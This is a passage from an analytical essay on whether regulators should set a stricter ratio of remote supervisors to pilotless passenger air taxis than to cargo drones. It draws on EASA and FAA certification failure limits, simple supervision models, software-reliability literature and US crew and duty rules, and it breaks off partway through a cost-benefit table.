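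The best reply is that public trust concerns regulators as well as companies and their customers. On its *Urban Air Mobility* page, EASA calls citizens' acceptance and confidence "essential", and eVTOL Insights reported that the agency would use its 2021 survey to prepare an impact assessment and a regulatory proposal. Developers depend on public acceptance too. In Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility* (2021), Gary Gysin, then Wisk's chief executive, listed social acceptance and regulatory approval among the challenges that pilotless air taxis had to meet for mass adoption.

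One company's crash can also damage trust in the others. If a company with one supervisor for every 50 aircraft has a fatal crash, a government may ground its more careful competitors as well. Each company therefore has too little reason to protect the whole industry's reputation, and a regulator can correct for this by requiring a stricter ratio.

This is a good argument for regulators to care about trust, but it doesn't show that a lower N would earn it. According to EASA's *Urban Air Mobility 10 Key Survey Results*, half of respondents would trust these services more if European authorities at all levels worked together on security and cybersecurity rules. Such rules need not require more supervisors. The public also includes people who live under the routes but will never buy a ticket. They may distrust a two-tonne freighter as much as an air taxi, so a limit based on their trust would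 have to cover both.

Trust is a more convincing reason for a low N in the first years of service. Eight of the 30 people in the HorizonUAM study thought a flight attendant was necessary only while air taxis were new. For *Consumer Willingness to Fly on Advanced Air Mobility*, Ison surveyed 975 Americans and found that most were interested in electric air taxis but planned to wait until a few months after service began to fly in one. If reluctance fades like this, a regulator could start passenger flights at a low N and raise it as the safety record grows. Justifying a permanent limit would require evidence that passengers still object to a high N once they are used to flying without a pilot.

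## How greater harm in a crash bears on the ratio

The most obvious reason to supervise passenger flights more closely is that a crash would probably kill the people on board, while a cargo aircraft carries nobody. When regulators certify an aircraft design, they already set numerical limits on how often a failure may happen, with stricter limits for failures that would hurt more people. Those limits apply to equipment, though, and deriving a limit on N from them takes several more steps.

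### How certification ties failure rates to harm

To get a type certificate, the regulator's approval of an aircraft design, a developer must list the ways each system could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Each failure then goes into a severity class, and each class has a maximum probability per flight hour. For small aeroplanes in the United States, the FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) gives the classes and limits. This is guidance, so developers can propose other methods.

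| Severity class | What the failure would do | Limit for the smallest aeroplanes | Limit for commuter aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; passengers in distress, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | So much work that nobody can rely on the crew, or a serious or fatal injury to a passenger | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
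| Catastrophic | Several deaths on board, or the death or incapacity of a pilot, normally with the loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

A limit of 10⁻⁶ means one failure in a million flight hours, and 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion. The smallest aeroplanes here typically have one piston engine and weigh up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes). The two classes between them and the commuter aeroplanes have limits of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures.

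Each limit applies to one kind of failure, so the allowed rate for the whole aircraft is higher. The FAA derived the limit for the smallest aeroplanes from accident records. Small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. Failures of the aeroplane's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each. Heavier aeroplanes had fewer fatal accidents, so the FAA gave them stricter limits.

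The thousandfold gap between the limits for the smallest aeroplanes and those for commuter aeroplanes therefore reflects past accident rates and cost as well as how many people a crash would kill. The FAA wanted owners of small aeroplanes to be able to afford better instruments, and it cites a study of an avionics programme in Alaska that linked the tiered limits to lower accident rates.

EASA's limits for air taxis depend more directly on the people involved. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024) describes SC-VTOL, EASA's certification rules for aircraft that take off vertically on more than two rotors. The rules now cover aircraft of up to 5.7 tonnes with up to nine passenger seats, according to EASA. Commercial passenger flights, and all flights over congested areas whatever they carry, need an aircraft in category Enhanced. Category Basic is for everything else, such as private flying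 or inspecting power lines in the countryside. The table gives the limit for each catastrophic failure.

| Passenger seats | Small aeroplane | SC-VTOL Basic | SC-VTOL Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2–6 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 7–9 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

EASA made the Basic limits ten times stricter than those for aeroplanes with the same number of seats because the technology is so new. An air taxi with four paying passengers has to meet a limit a hundred times stricter than a Basic aircraft with one seat. EASA counts a single death, on board or on the ground, as catastrophic for Enhanced aircraft, while only several deaths count as catastrophic for Basic aircraft. EASA first wrote SC-VTOL for aircraft with a crew on board, so applying these limits to a pilotless air taxi is an assumption, although EASA seems unlikely to accept weaker limits.

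The limits also determine which failures a flight has to survive. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA (SC-VTOL + MOC)* (2024) require an Enhanced aircraft to be capable of continued safe flight and landing, meaning that it can still reach its destination or a landing site chosen in advance. A Basic aircraft only has to come down under control. Tauszig gives the example of an aircraft with eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 flight hours. Two particular batteries fail together about once in 10⁸ hours, which is too often to ignore under a limit of 10⁻⁹, but three fail together far more rarely, so the operator has to plan for losing two. In the example, this leaves a range of only two to four nautical miles, so the route needs a landing site within that distance at every point. Most decisions about a failed battery are therefore made before takeoff,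 and the supervisor has less to do if one fails.

### Limits with nobody on board

The FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure mentions only deaths on board, so, read literally, it would never apply to an uncrewed freighter. For aircraft without people, regulators start from third-party risk, the risk to people on the ground or in other aircraft. In its simplest form,

rate of fatal accidents = rate of losing control × chance that a loss of control kills someone

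An operator flying over empty fields can lose control of aircraft more often than one flying over a city and still cause the same number of deaths. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI* quotes a commenter who put the target at one death per million flight hours at every level of SAIL, a scale of risk for drone operations that runs from I to VI. The commenter expected one death for every 1,000 losses of control at level III and one for every ten at level V. On those figures, an operator could lose control once in 1,000 flight hours at level III but only once in 100,000 at level V. EASA noted the comment without confirming the figures.

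At level VI, the highest, EASA limits the probability of each catastrophic failure to 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. At levels V and VI, it presumes that losing the aircraft will kill someone unless the operator has taken measures to prevent that. Several commenters found the limits arbitrary and too conservative compared with those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that riskier operations need stricter limits, and it made no fundamental change. These rules cover light uncrewed aircraft, so a freighter of several tonnes might face different ones.

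The limit is ten times looser for the riskiest uncrewed flights than for an air taxi, and the difference is much larger for a parcel drone over farmland. But EASA's method for levels V and VI assumes one aircraft per control station, so the 10⁻⁸ limit can't show how many aircraft one person could safely watch.

### From a worse crash to a smaller N

The argument that greater harm justifies a stricter supervision ratio has four steps:

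1. A crash with passengers on board kills more people, on average, than a crash of the same aircraft with cargo.
2. Regulators should therefore tolerate fewer crashes of passenger aircraft.
3. A supervisor who is busy with one aircraft may miss trouble on another, which causes some crashes that an attentive supervisor would have prevented.
4. Each supervisor should therefore watch fewer passenger aircraft than cargo aircraft.

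Few people would dispute step 1. Step 2 matches what regulators do, although EASA's reason is not the number of deaths. Tauszig explains that a fare-paying passenger gets the highest level of safety however many other passengers there are. Tauszig measures safety in deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, which doesn't change with the number of seats filled, because each extra passenger adds to both the deaths in a crash and the passenger-kilometres flown. On this view, one passenger has as strong a claim to a low crash rate as nine, so the required safety depends on whether anyone is on board, not on how many people are.

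Air taxis flying within a city would cause about 83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres at a limit of 10⁻⁷, 8.3 at 10⁻⁸ and 0.83 at 10⁻⁹. Cars cause 2.7, buses 0.23 and airlines 0.06. That is why EASA considered 10⁻⁹ the loosest acceptable limit for commercial passengers. The air taxi figures count only random equipment failures, while the others count every cause. In conventional aviation, operational causes make safety about ten times worse. If that held for air taxis, they would cause about eight deaths per billion passenger-kilometres even at 10⁻⁹, three times as many as cars.

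This helps the case for close supervision, because a person might prevent operational accidents, such as flying into bad weather. But the FAA says that pilots' decisions cause most accidents, particularly in small private aeroplanes, though correct action by pilots has prevented some. A supervisor with more time per aircraft has more chances to cause an accident as well as to prevent one.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because it holds only if the supervisor can prevent the crash. If an air taxi's flight controls fail completely, or its command link is down, the supervisor can't save it. Suppose that at 1:20, one crash in ten happens because a distracted supervisor missed a chance to save the aircraft, and the other nine would have happened whoever was watching. Giving every aircraft its own supervisor would then cut the crash rate by at most 10%.

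The useful quantity is the supervisor's safety credit, the part of the required safety that the safety assessment assumes a human will supply. Under existing guidance, this credit is all or nothing. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A developer may assume that the crew will do a task correctly, with a probability of one, if the task is reasonable, the crew has enough time and the workload isn't excessive. Otherwise, the developer can't count on the crew for that task.

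The number of aircraft per supervisor (N) therefore matters because too many aircraft make the workload excessive, and the developer can then no longer claim safety credit for the supervisor. The test for excessive workload is the same whether a mistake would kill four people or none, although an official reviewing a passenger aircraft may well apply it more cautiously.

A failure's severity class also depends partly on workload. For one aircraft, a closed landing site means a change of flight plan, which the FAA uses as an example of a minor effect. If one supervisor had twenty aircraft heading for that site, the same closure could overload the supervisor badly enough to fit the description of a hazardous failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or stricter. This stretches the FAA's classes, which were written for a crew in one cockpit. Landing sites will surely close more often than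 once in 100,000 hours. An operator could solve the problem by assigning fewer aircraft to each supervisor or by using software that chose the diversions without help, and it would have to do one or the other for cargo drones too.

### What a distracted supervisor costs

A simple model shows how much a lower N could help when the supervisor is the last defence. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

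Each aircraft needs ordinary attention on average once every ten flight hours, for five minutes. Very rarely, an aircraft has a serious event in which only a person can save it. A supervisor who is free at that moment fails to save it 1% of the time, and one who is busy with another aircraft always fails.

One aircraft takes up 0.1 × 5/60 = 1/120 of the supervisor's time. If calls for attention arrive at random, the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 aircraft needs attention when the serious event begins is 1 − e^(−(N − 1)/120). The chance that the supervisor fails is then

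p(N) = 1 − 0.99 × e^(−(N − 1)/120)

The crash rate from this cause is p(N) times the rate of serious events. Keeping it to one loss per billion flight hours requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ / p(N) serious events per flight hour.

| Supervision ratio | Chance that the supervisor is busy elsewhere | Chance that the supervisor fails | Highest tolerable rate of serious events, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
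| 1:1 | 0% | 1.0% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1:3 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1:20 | 14.6% | 15.5% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Moving from 1:20 to 1:1 makes the supervisor about 15 times less likely to fail, and moving to Wisk's proposed 1:3 makes failure about six times less likely. The limits for catastrophic failures differ by more than that, by a factor of a hundred within SC-VTOL and a thousand within the FAA's guidance. If a regulator made the tolerable crash rate ten times lower because an aircraft carried people, an operator at 1:20 would have to move to 1:1 to meet the new limit through supervision alone. If the regulator made it a hundred times lower, even 1:1 wouldn't be enough. Most of the improvement would have to come from making serious events rarer.

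The factor of 15 depends heavily on the assumption that a free supervisor fails in 1% of events. If the failure rate were one in 1,000, going from 1:20 to 1:1 would reduce failures by a factor of nearly 150, enough to close a hundredfold gap. If it were one in ten, the reduction would be only a factor of 2.3. The true rate is hard to know because supervisors would hardly ever face the event. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, someone who watched one aircraft for 1,500 hours a year would see one event in about 6,700 years. Supervisors could practise only in a simulator, where they would probably be expecting something to go wrong, so the true failure rate may well be higher than the rate measured there.

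Assuming that a busy supervisor always fails makes a high N look worse than it is, since a good alarm could make the supervisor drop a routine task. Assuming that calls arrive at random has the opposite effect, because a storm could affect all the aircraft at once. Suppose the supervisor then deals with them in random order, without knowing which one is in serious trouble, and only the first gets help in time. The aircraft in serious trouble would not get help in time in 67% of cases at 1:3 and 95% at 1:20, so 1:3 would be barely better than 1:20, and only 1:1 would help much.

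An operator also has cheaper ways to get the same benefit as a lower N. Suppose it has 60 aircraft in the air:

| Arrangement for 60 aircraft | Supervisors needed | Chance that nobody saves the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20, each supervisor alone | 3 | 15.5% |
| 1:3, each supervisor alone | 20 | 2.6% |
| 3:60, a team sharing all the aircraft | 3 | 2.4% |
| 1:20, with software handling nine in ten ordinary calls | 3 | 2.6% |

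The team does well because a serious event goes unanswered only if all three people are busy, which happens about 1.4% of the time. This assumes that any of them can take over an unfamiliar aircraft immediately, which is optimistic, and a storm could keep all three busy at once. But the operator could spend the wages it would have paid 17 extra supervisors on better software or on practising handovers. If the aim is fewer deaths, a regulator would do better to limit the chance that nobody is free to respond and let the operator choose how to meet the limit.

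### A freighter over a city

Step 1 of the severity argument has an obvious objection. On a crowded street, the people under an air taxi or a freighter could outnumber the air taxi's passengers. EASA's category rules support this objection. An aircraft that flies over a congested area needs to be in category Enhanced even if it carries only crates, so a freighter over a city has the same limit of 10⁻⁹ as an air taxi. (Whether this means that certification has already accounted for the people on board is a separate dispute.)

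The best reply is that every crash of a passenger aircraft endangers its passengers, but only some endanger people on the ground. Passengers are at risk for the whole flight, while a resident is at risk from each aircraft only for the few seconds it takes to pass. Tauszig adds that an operator can protect people on the ground by keeping to flight corridors, but no change to the operation would protect passengers if the flight controls failed.

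How much passengers raise the average number of deaths per crash depends on the route. Suppose an aircraft follows a river, and one crash in ten kills one person on the ground. A crash with cargo then causes 0.1 deaths on average. If the aircraft carries four passengers and all of them die, the average is 4.1, or 41 times as many. Now suppose the aircraft flies over packed streets and every crash kills ten people on the ground. The average is 10 deaths with cargo and 14 with the four passengers, an increase of only 40%.

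On the river route, the reply gives a good reason to tolerate fewer crashes with passengers on board. US rules already allow a similar difference by exempting freight airlines from the pilot-rest limits that passenger airlines must follow. That reason could justify a lower N for air taxis than for freighters on the same route, but only for events that a supervisor can affect. Even then, the model above suggests that lowering N would reduce crashes by much less than the forty-fold difference in deaths would call for. Over crowded streets, the people below justify almost as much protection as the people below and on board together, so a freighter that must cross those streets to reach its depot should have nearly the same N as an air taxi.

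## The case that certified automation makes the payload irrelevant

Developers want to design aircraft that never need a supervisor to save them, and if they succeed, the payload seems irrelevant to the supervision ratio. On this argument, the regulator has already certified that the aircraft can finish its flight, or end it safely, without human help, and it set the limits on catastrophic failures knowing that people would be on board. Also lowering N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, would restrict the operator twice for the same risk. The supervisor is left with only ordinary work, so N should depend only on the amount of that work.

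Suppose carrying people tightens the limit on each catastrophic failure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the developer meets the new limit with extra batteries and flight computers. If the regulator also requires one supervisor for every 3 aircraft instead of every 20, the operator in the earlier 60-aircraft example has to pay for 17 more supervisors as well, mostly to guard against crashes that the extra equipment has already made a hundred times rarer.

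Aviation has a precedent for setting crew numbers by workload. FAA guidance on the minimum crew of large airliners calls for assessing each crew member's workload in realistic conditions, and manufacturers are expected to fix most problems by redesigning systems or sharing tasks more evenly. The rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers functions such as communications, engine monitoring and command decisions, most of which are the same with freight on board.

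Robotics researchers estimate N in a similar way. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for controlling drone fleets, describes a measure called fan-out. In its simplest form it is

N = activity time / interaction time

where activity time is how long a drone keeps working after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person needs to give one. A drone that works for ten minutes on a 30-second instruction gives N = 20. The payload affects this only if it changes one of the two times, as passengers would if their calls took up the supervisor's attention.

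### When nobody can command the aircraft

Boeing's plan for a lost command link is the clearest example for this argument. The aircraft tries to reconnect and keeps flying the route that air traffic control last cleared. If it can't reconnect, its transponder sends 7400, the code for a lost link. The supervisor then tells controllers through another channel that the aircraft is following its lost-link procedure. Boeing assumes that an aircraft in this state can still complete the flight safely even with a propulsion fault, a battery fault or the loss of GPS.

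While the link is down, nobody on the ground can change the flight, so in control terms the aircraft has zero supervisors. Boeing doesn't describe this as a ratio, but a regulator that accepts zero supervisors for part of a flight would struggle to explain why one supervisor for twenty aircraft is too few for the rest.

One good explanation is that lost links should be rare. Let q be the fraction of flying time without a link, and s the rate per flight hour of events in which only a person could save the aircraft. The rate of crashes during lost links is then

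q × s

If q is one in 1,000 and s is 10⁻⁶, their product is 10⁻⁹, which meets the strictest limit. If the same aircraft never had a supervisor, its crash rate from these events would be s, a thousand times too high. A regulator could therefore accept the lost-link plan and still insist on close supervision whenever the link works. The lost-link argument succeeds only if s is below the limit, so that the aircraft would be safe enough even if the link failed at take-off on every flight. Developers who use the argument should have to show that it is.

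Boeing's plan relies on people more for some functions than for others. Software alone keeps the aircraft stable, and no one can intervene, so the number of aircraft per supervisor makes no difference there. In a contingency, the supervisor can override the software. China requires a pilot to be able to override the aircraft. But Boeing also makes the supervisor responsible for checking, before and during the flight, that the route avoids bad weather, terrain and other traffic. If the safety assessment relies on that check, it gives the supervisor some safety credit, and a supervisor with too many aircraft might not do the check properly.

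Passengers also complicate what it means to complete a flight safely. If someone has a heart attack just after the link fails, the aircraft could land exactly as designed, but 15 minutes too late. The same delay wouldn't affect crates. However, a lower N wouldn't help the passenger, because no supervisor could divert the aircraft without the link.

### Safety without an assumed pilot

*A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (2025), from the standards body ASTM, makes a more careful version of the argument. Two of its nine contributors work for Wisk. The paper discusses the FAA's design rules for small aeroplanes, many of which mention a pilot. It argues that each rule exists to prevent a hazard, such as a stall or an undetected fire, and that the hazard remains when there is no pilot on board. An uncrewed aircraft must therefore prevent it through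 its own design and systems, without relying on functions that designers assume a pilot will perform.

The contributors reject a suggestion to make every failure limit ten times stricter for aircraft with no pilot on board. They call it arbitrary because the existing method already adjusts for the pilot's absence. In their example, a failure that a pilot would deal with counts as minor and is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. If nobody can deal with it, the same failure may count as catastrophic, and the limit drops to once in ten million hours.

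This example also shows how much a remote supervisor's safety credit could matter. Suppose the failure happens once in 10,000 hours. The aircraft easily meets the limit if the regulator accepts that the supervisor will deal with the failure, but misses it by a factor of 1,000 otherwise. The developer can close the gap with better equipment, or claim the credit and keep N low enough for the claim to be believable.

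The white paper covers only aircraft design, not operating rules or command authority. It supports the claim that an aircraft should be safe by itself, but does not address whether N should depend on the payload. Some of its design requirements do depend on the payload. It would require an intercom to the remote crew on passenger aircraft but not on cargo aircraft, and it leaves open whether passengers should be able to reach a fire extinguisher.

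### Failures that nobody listed

A safety assessment can only count failures that somebody thought of. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers have to state exactly what they are claiming. According to ASTM's contributors, the industry has agreed methods for analysing combinations of equipment failures, but no guidelines for checking that a list of automated functions covers everything the aircraft might meet in service. The list might include a crane beside the landing site, a sudden gust and a flock of birds, but not all three at once.

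Software faults are a bigger gap. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) pointed out that the 10⁻⁹ limit for airliners did not cover them. The certification guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because its writers didn't trust any method of estimating them, so it asked for good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives the same reason for offering no guidance on predicting failure rates.

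This weakens the objection that a stricter ratio counts passenger risk twice. The failure limits account for the people on board when a battery dies, but they cover mistakes in the software that replaced the pilot much less well. A regulator could reasonably accept the developer's figures for batteries and still set a lower N to guard against failures whose frequency nobody can estimate.

Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that an aircraft's crash rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but thinks there is a 10% chance that an unknown fault makes it 10⁻⁶. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible fault. Such a fault would be more deadly with passengers on board, because on the river route described earlier, a crash with four passengers kills about 40 times as many people as a crash with crates.

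Closer supervision is a worthwhile safeguard against an unknown fault only if the supervisor would notice the fault and could do something about it. A supervisor whose screen shows what the faulty software reports may see nothing wrong. Boredom can also make hazards harder to handle. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how long periods of routine monitoring cause people to disengage, after which a rare hazard suddenly demands their full attention. A supervisor responsible for only one aircraft would have the most routine monitoring.

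Pilots on board don't always act as designers expect. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed human factors recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its list of topics for reform includes assumptions about the flight crew and pilot response times. If designers can misjudge two trained pilots in a cockpit, a regulator shouldn't give much safety credit to a remote supervisor for handling unforeseen events.

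### Why testing can't settle the matter

Flight testing would take too long to remove the doubt. By the rule used earlier for rare events, a developer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to fly that many hours.

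Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA in 1993. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that 10,000 copies running continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. They also showed that finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the last few faults appear too rarely. For one program in their analysis, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken about 340,000 years.

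Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record should give to someone with no other information. After t₀ hours without a failure, they put the chance of another t hours without one at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a million hours without a crash, the chance of a second million without one is 50%. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft had that record and flew 2 million hours in the next year, its chance of getting through the year without a crash would be one in three. A more optimistic estimate would require other evidence, such as proofs about the software or experience with similar designs.

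More recent work on driverless cars has the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats the conclusion that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long for some systems. *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to demonstrate the rate of rare catastrophic events by mileage, and updates confidence as different kinds of evidence accumulate.

Developers can fairly reply that airliners already fly passengers with software whose failure rate nobody has proved. If regulators required proof by testing, they would have to ground those aircraft too. But airliners' safety record comes from flights with two pilots on board, so it doesn't show how the software would perform without them.

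Simulation helps to some extent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and detects wrong answers. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since it depends on the system and the evidence.

It is just as hard to prove that a supervisor would reliably handle an event that one person would see once in thousands of years. This lack of proof is a reason to add independent protection, which need not be human. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate safety mechanism. On an air taxi, that could be a simple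 second computer, with its own sensors, that can only fly the aircraft to the nearest landing site.

### One fault in many aircraft

Certification limits apply to a single aircraft, but N matters most when several aircraft need help at once. Twenty air taxis with the same software will make the same mistake if they receive the same bad data. Boeing expects outside companies to supply traffic information, weather data, databases and the command link. A wrong database entry for one vertiport could reach every aircraft heading there, and an outage at the link provider could cut the command link to a whole fleet.

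Designers often protect a single aircraft by having different teams write separate versions of a program and using a vote among the outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If shared failures happened once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal one.

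Suppose a shared fault leaves every aircraft waiting for a decision from its supervisor, and each decision takes two minutes. With one supervisor for three aircraft, the last aircraft waits four minutes for the supervisor's attention. With one for 20, it waits 38 minutes, which is longer than the flights Boeing envisions. Other supervisors could not help because they would be just as busy.

This is a strong reason to limit N, but it applies to freighters as well, because uncrewed freighters with the same software would wait in the same queue. The payload matters only if the operator can accept losing some of the aircraft, for example by letting a freighter come down in a river. If all the command links fail at once, supervisors can't direct any aircraft, although each still has to report N aircraft to air traffic control. In that case, the aircraft's own fallback matters far more than the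 ratio.

### Starting at 1:1

Raising N gradually, suggested earlier as a way to build trust, could also address doubts about safety if passenger flights started at 1:1. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator deploys in stages to limit the risk while confidence is low. After each stage, a deliberately cautious calculation estimates the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period, and that estimate rises as safe operation continues.

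Crash records are a poor guide for these steps. In the earlier model of a distracted supervisor, events that only a person can handle had to be rarer than 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for a 1:3 ratio to be acceptable. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 40 years without such an event to show this with 95% confidence. It would need about 230 years for 1:20 and 15 years for 1:1. Passenger service would have to begin before anyone had shown that it met the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that a system might face less stringent requirements early in its life, but they saw this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

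More frequent events are a better guide. Suppose a landing site closes about once every 100 flight hours, and the software has to find another. To show that the software fails in fewer than one in 10,000 closures, the fleet would need 30,000 closures without a failure, which would take about 18 months. The operator would have to count the times a supervisor stepped in, because an attentive supervisor at 1:1 can hide the software's mistakes. It could then rerun each of those flights in a simulator to see what the aircraft would have done on its own.

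How quickly N can rise also depends on which flight hours count. A software update can introduce new faults, so hours flown before it count in full only if the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe. If the payload makes no difference to the automation, the operator can log many of the hours carrying cargo, as long as it uses the same aircraft, routes and vertiports. Reliability in one environment is a poor guide to reliability in another, so a regulator couldn't learn much about flights over a city from hours over empty farmland.

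### Taking the supervisor out of the assessment

A regulator can settle most of this dispute for a particular aircraft by removing the supervisor from the safety assessment and checking whether the aircraft still meets its safety limits. For each failure and outside event, the developer assumes the supervisor does nothing and reclassifies the result for the actual payload and route. The developer should use only failure rates that the evidence supports, and include faults that affect several aircraft at once.

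In the closed-site example, suppose the software fails to find another site in one of every 10,000 closures, and the aircraft is then lost unless the supervisor picks a site. If a closure occurs once every 100 flight hours, the supervisor is needed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The severity classes and limits below are illustrative.

| The same aircraft carrying | Loss of the aircraft counts as | Limit per flight hour | Result without a supervisor |
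|---|---|---|---|
| Four passengers, on any route | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁷ | Misses the limit by a factor of ten |
| Crates over crowded streets | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁷ | Misses the limit by a factor of ten |
| Crates along a river | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Meets the limit with a tenfold margin |

The safety case for the passenger flight relies on the supervisor to choose another landing site if the planned one closes, and this limits N, the number of aircraft each supervisor can oversee. Suppose each aircraft has enough battery to wait four minutes, and the supervisor needs one minute to choose a site. If all of the supervisor's aircraft could be heading for the closed site, N can't be higher than four. The same limit applies to cargo flights over crowded streets. The safety case for the river flight doesn't rely on the supervisor when a site closes, so its N can be higher.

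The payload therefore affects N here through the failure limit. A regulator that set the ratio at 1:4 for this reason and then lowered N further because of the passengers would be counting the same harm twice.

The difference would disappear if the developer added a separate fallback that found a site 99 of every 100 times the main software failed. The event would then happen once in 100 million flight hours, and all three flights would meet their limits without a supervisor. If the rest of the assessment gave the same result, the payload would not be a safety reason to lower N for flight control. Passenger flights might still need a lower N if supervisors had to deal with people in the cabin.

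## Existing crew rules that already separate passengers from freight

Regulators have long had to decide whether piloted aircraft need more crew for passengers than for freight. In the United States, the answer depends on the size of the aircraft and the kind of operator. Small commercial carriers fly under Part 135 (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of July 2026). Larger airlines fly under Part 121, which requires at least two pilots on every flight (Borer, Blaesser and Patterson, *Regulatory Considerations for Future Regional Air Mobility Aircraft*).

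| Kind of flight | With passengers | With freight only |
|---|---|---|
| Small carrier, instrument flight rules, up to nine passenger seats | Two pilots, or one pilot and an approved autopilot | One pilot, if the aircraft's certification allows it |
| Small carrier, ten or more passenger seats | Two pilots, whatever the autopilot can do | One pilot, if the aircraft has no such seats and its certification allows it |
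| Large airline | Two pilots | Two pilots |
| Large airline, modern limits on pilots' working hours | Compulsory | Optional |

### A second pilot or an autopilot

Under instrument flight rules, often used because of cloud, a pilot flies by instruments along a route that controllers have cleared. Section 135.101 requires a small carrier to have a second pilot in the aircraft when it flies passengers this way, unless section 135.105 applies. The requirement does not apply if the same aircraft carries only mail. The weather, radio calls and cockpit are the same on both flights, so only the passengers can account for the extra pilot.

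Section 135.105 lets an autopilot take the second pilot's place. The autopilot must be able to maintain flight and manoeuvre the aircraft about all three axes (pitch, roll and yaw), and the carrier must show the FAA that it can operate safely this way. On commuter flights, the pilot also needs at least 100 hours in command of that model. In *Requirements for Issuing Operations Specification A015* (2015), the FAA told its inspectors to stop recording these approvals as deviations from the second-pilot rule, 135.101, because 135.105 already authorises them.

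Section 135.101 can be cited in favor of a stricter supervision ratio for passenger flights. Section 135.105 supports the view that payload is irrelevant once automation is proven, because a passenger flight with an FAA-approved autopilot needs only one pilot, just like a mail flight. Together they suggest a compromise for ground supervision, in which a regulator could assign fewer aircraft to each supervisor on passenger flights by default, then allow the same number as for cargo once the operator shows that its automation does the work the extra attention was meant to do.

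The FAA limits the exception, though. Even with an autopilot, an aircraft needs a second pilot if it has ten or more passenger seats or is making a Category II approach, a landing approach in very poor visibility. Wisk's aircraft, with up to four passengers, would be well below the seat limit.

The autopilot also replaces only the assistant. If it disconnects in cloud, a pilot on board can take over, whereas Wisk's supervisor has no flight controls. Years of charter flights with one pilot and an autopilot are therefore weak evidence about flights with no pilot on board.

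### Tired pilots and the price of a crash

In 2010 the FAA proposed a single set of limits on working hours and rest for all airline pilots because it considered the causes of fatigue universal. *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the final rule, made these limits mandatory for passenger airlines but optional for freight airlines. They form Part 117 of the regulations.

The FAA cited a study in which duty periods of 13 hours or more were over five times as common among pilots who had accidents as among pilots in general. It concluded that a 16-hour duty period without relief pilots was almost always unsafe for passenger flights. Freight airlines could still schedule such periods under the older rules, though the FAA didn't claim that freight pilots tire more slowly.

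The FAA based the difference on a comparison of costs and benefits over ten years. Freight airlines had argued that a freight crash would mainly destroy property, and the FAA agreed that the rule would have far less benefit on freight flights. It published a corrected analysis in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) after finding errors in its estimate of the freight airlines' costs.

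| Flights covered | Cost of the rule | Benefit the FAA could quantify |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, 2012 | $390 million | $376 million (base case) to $716 million (high case) |
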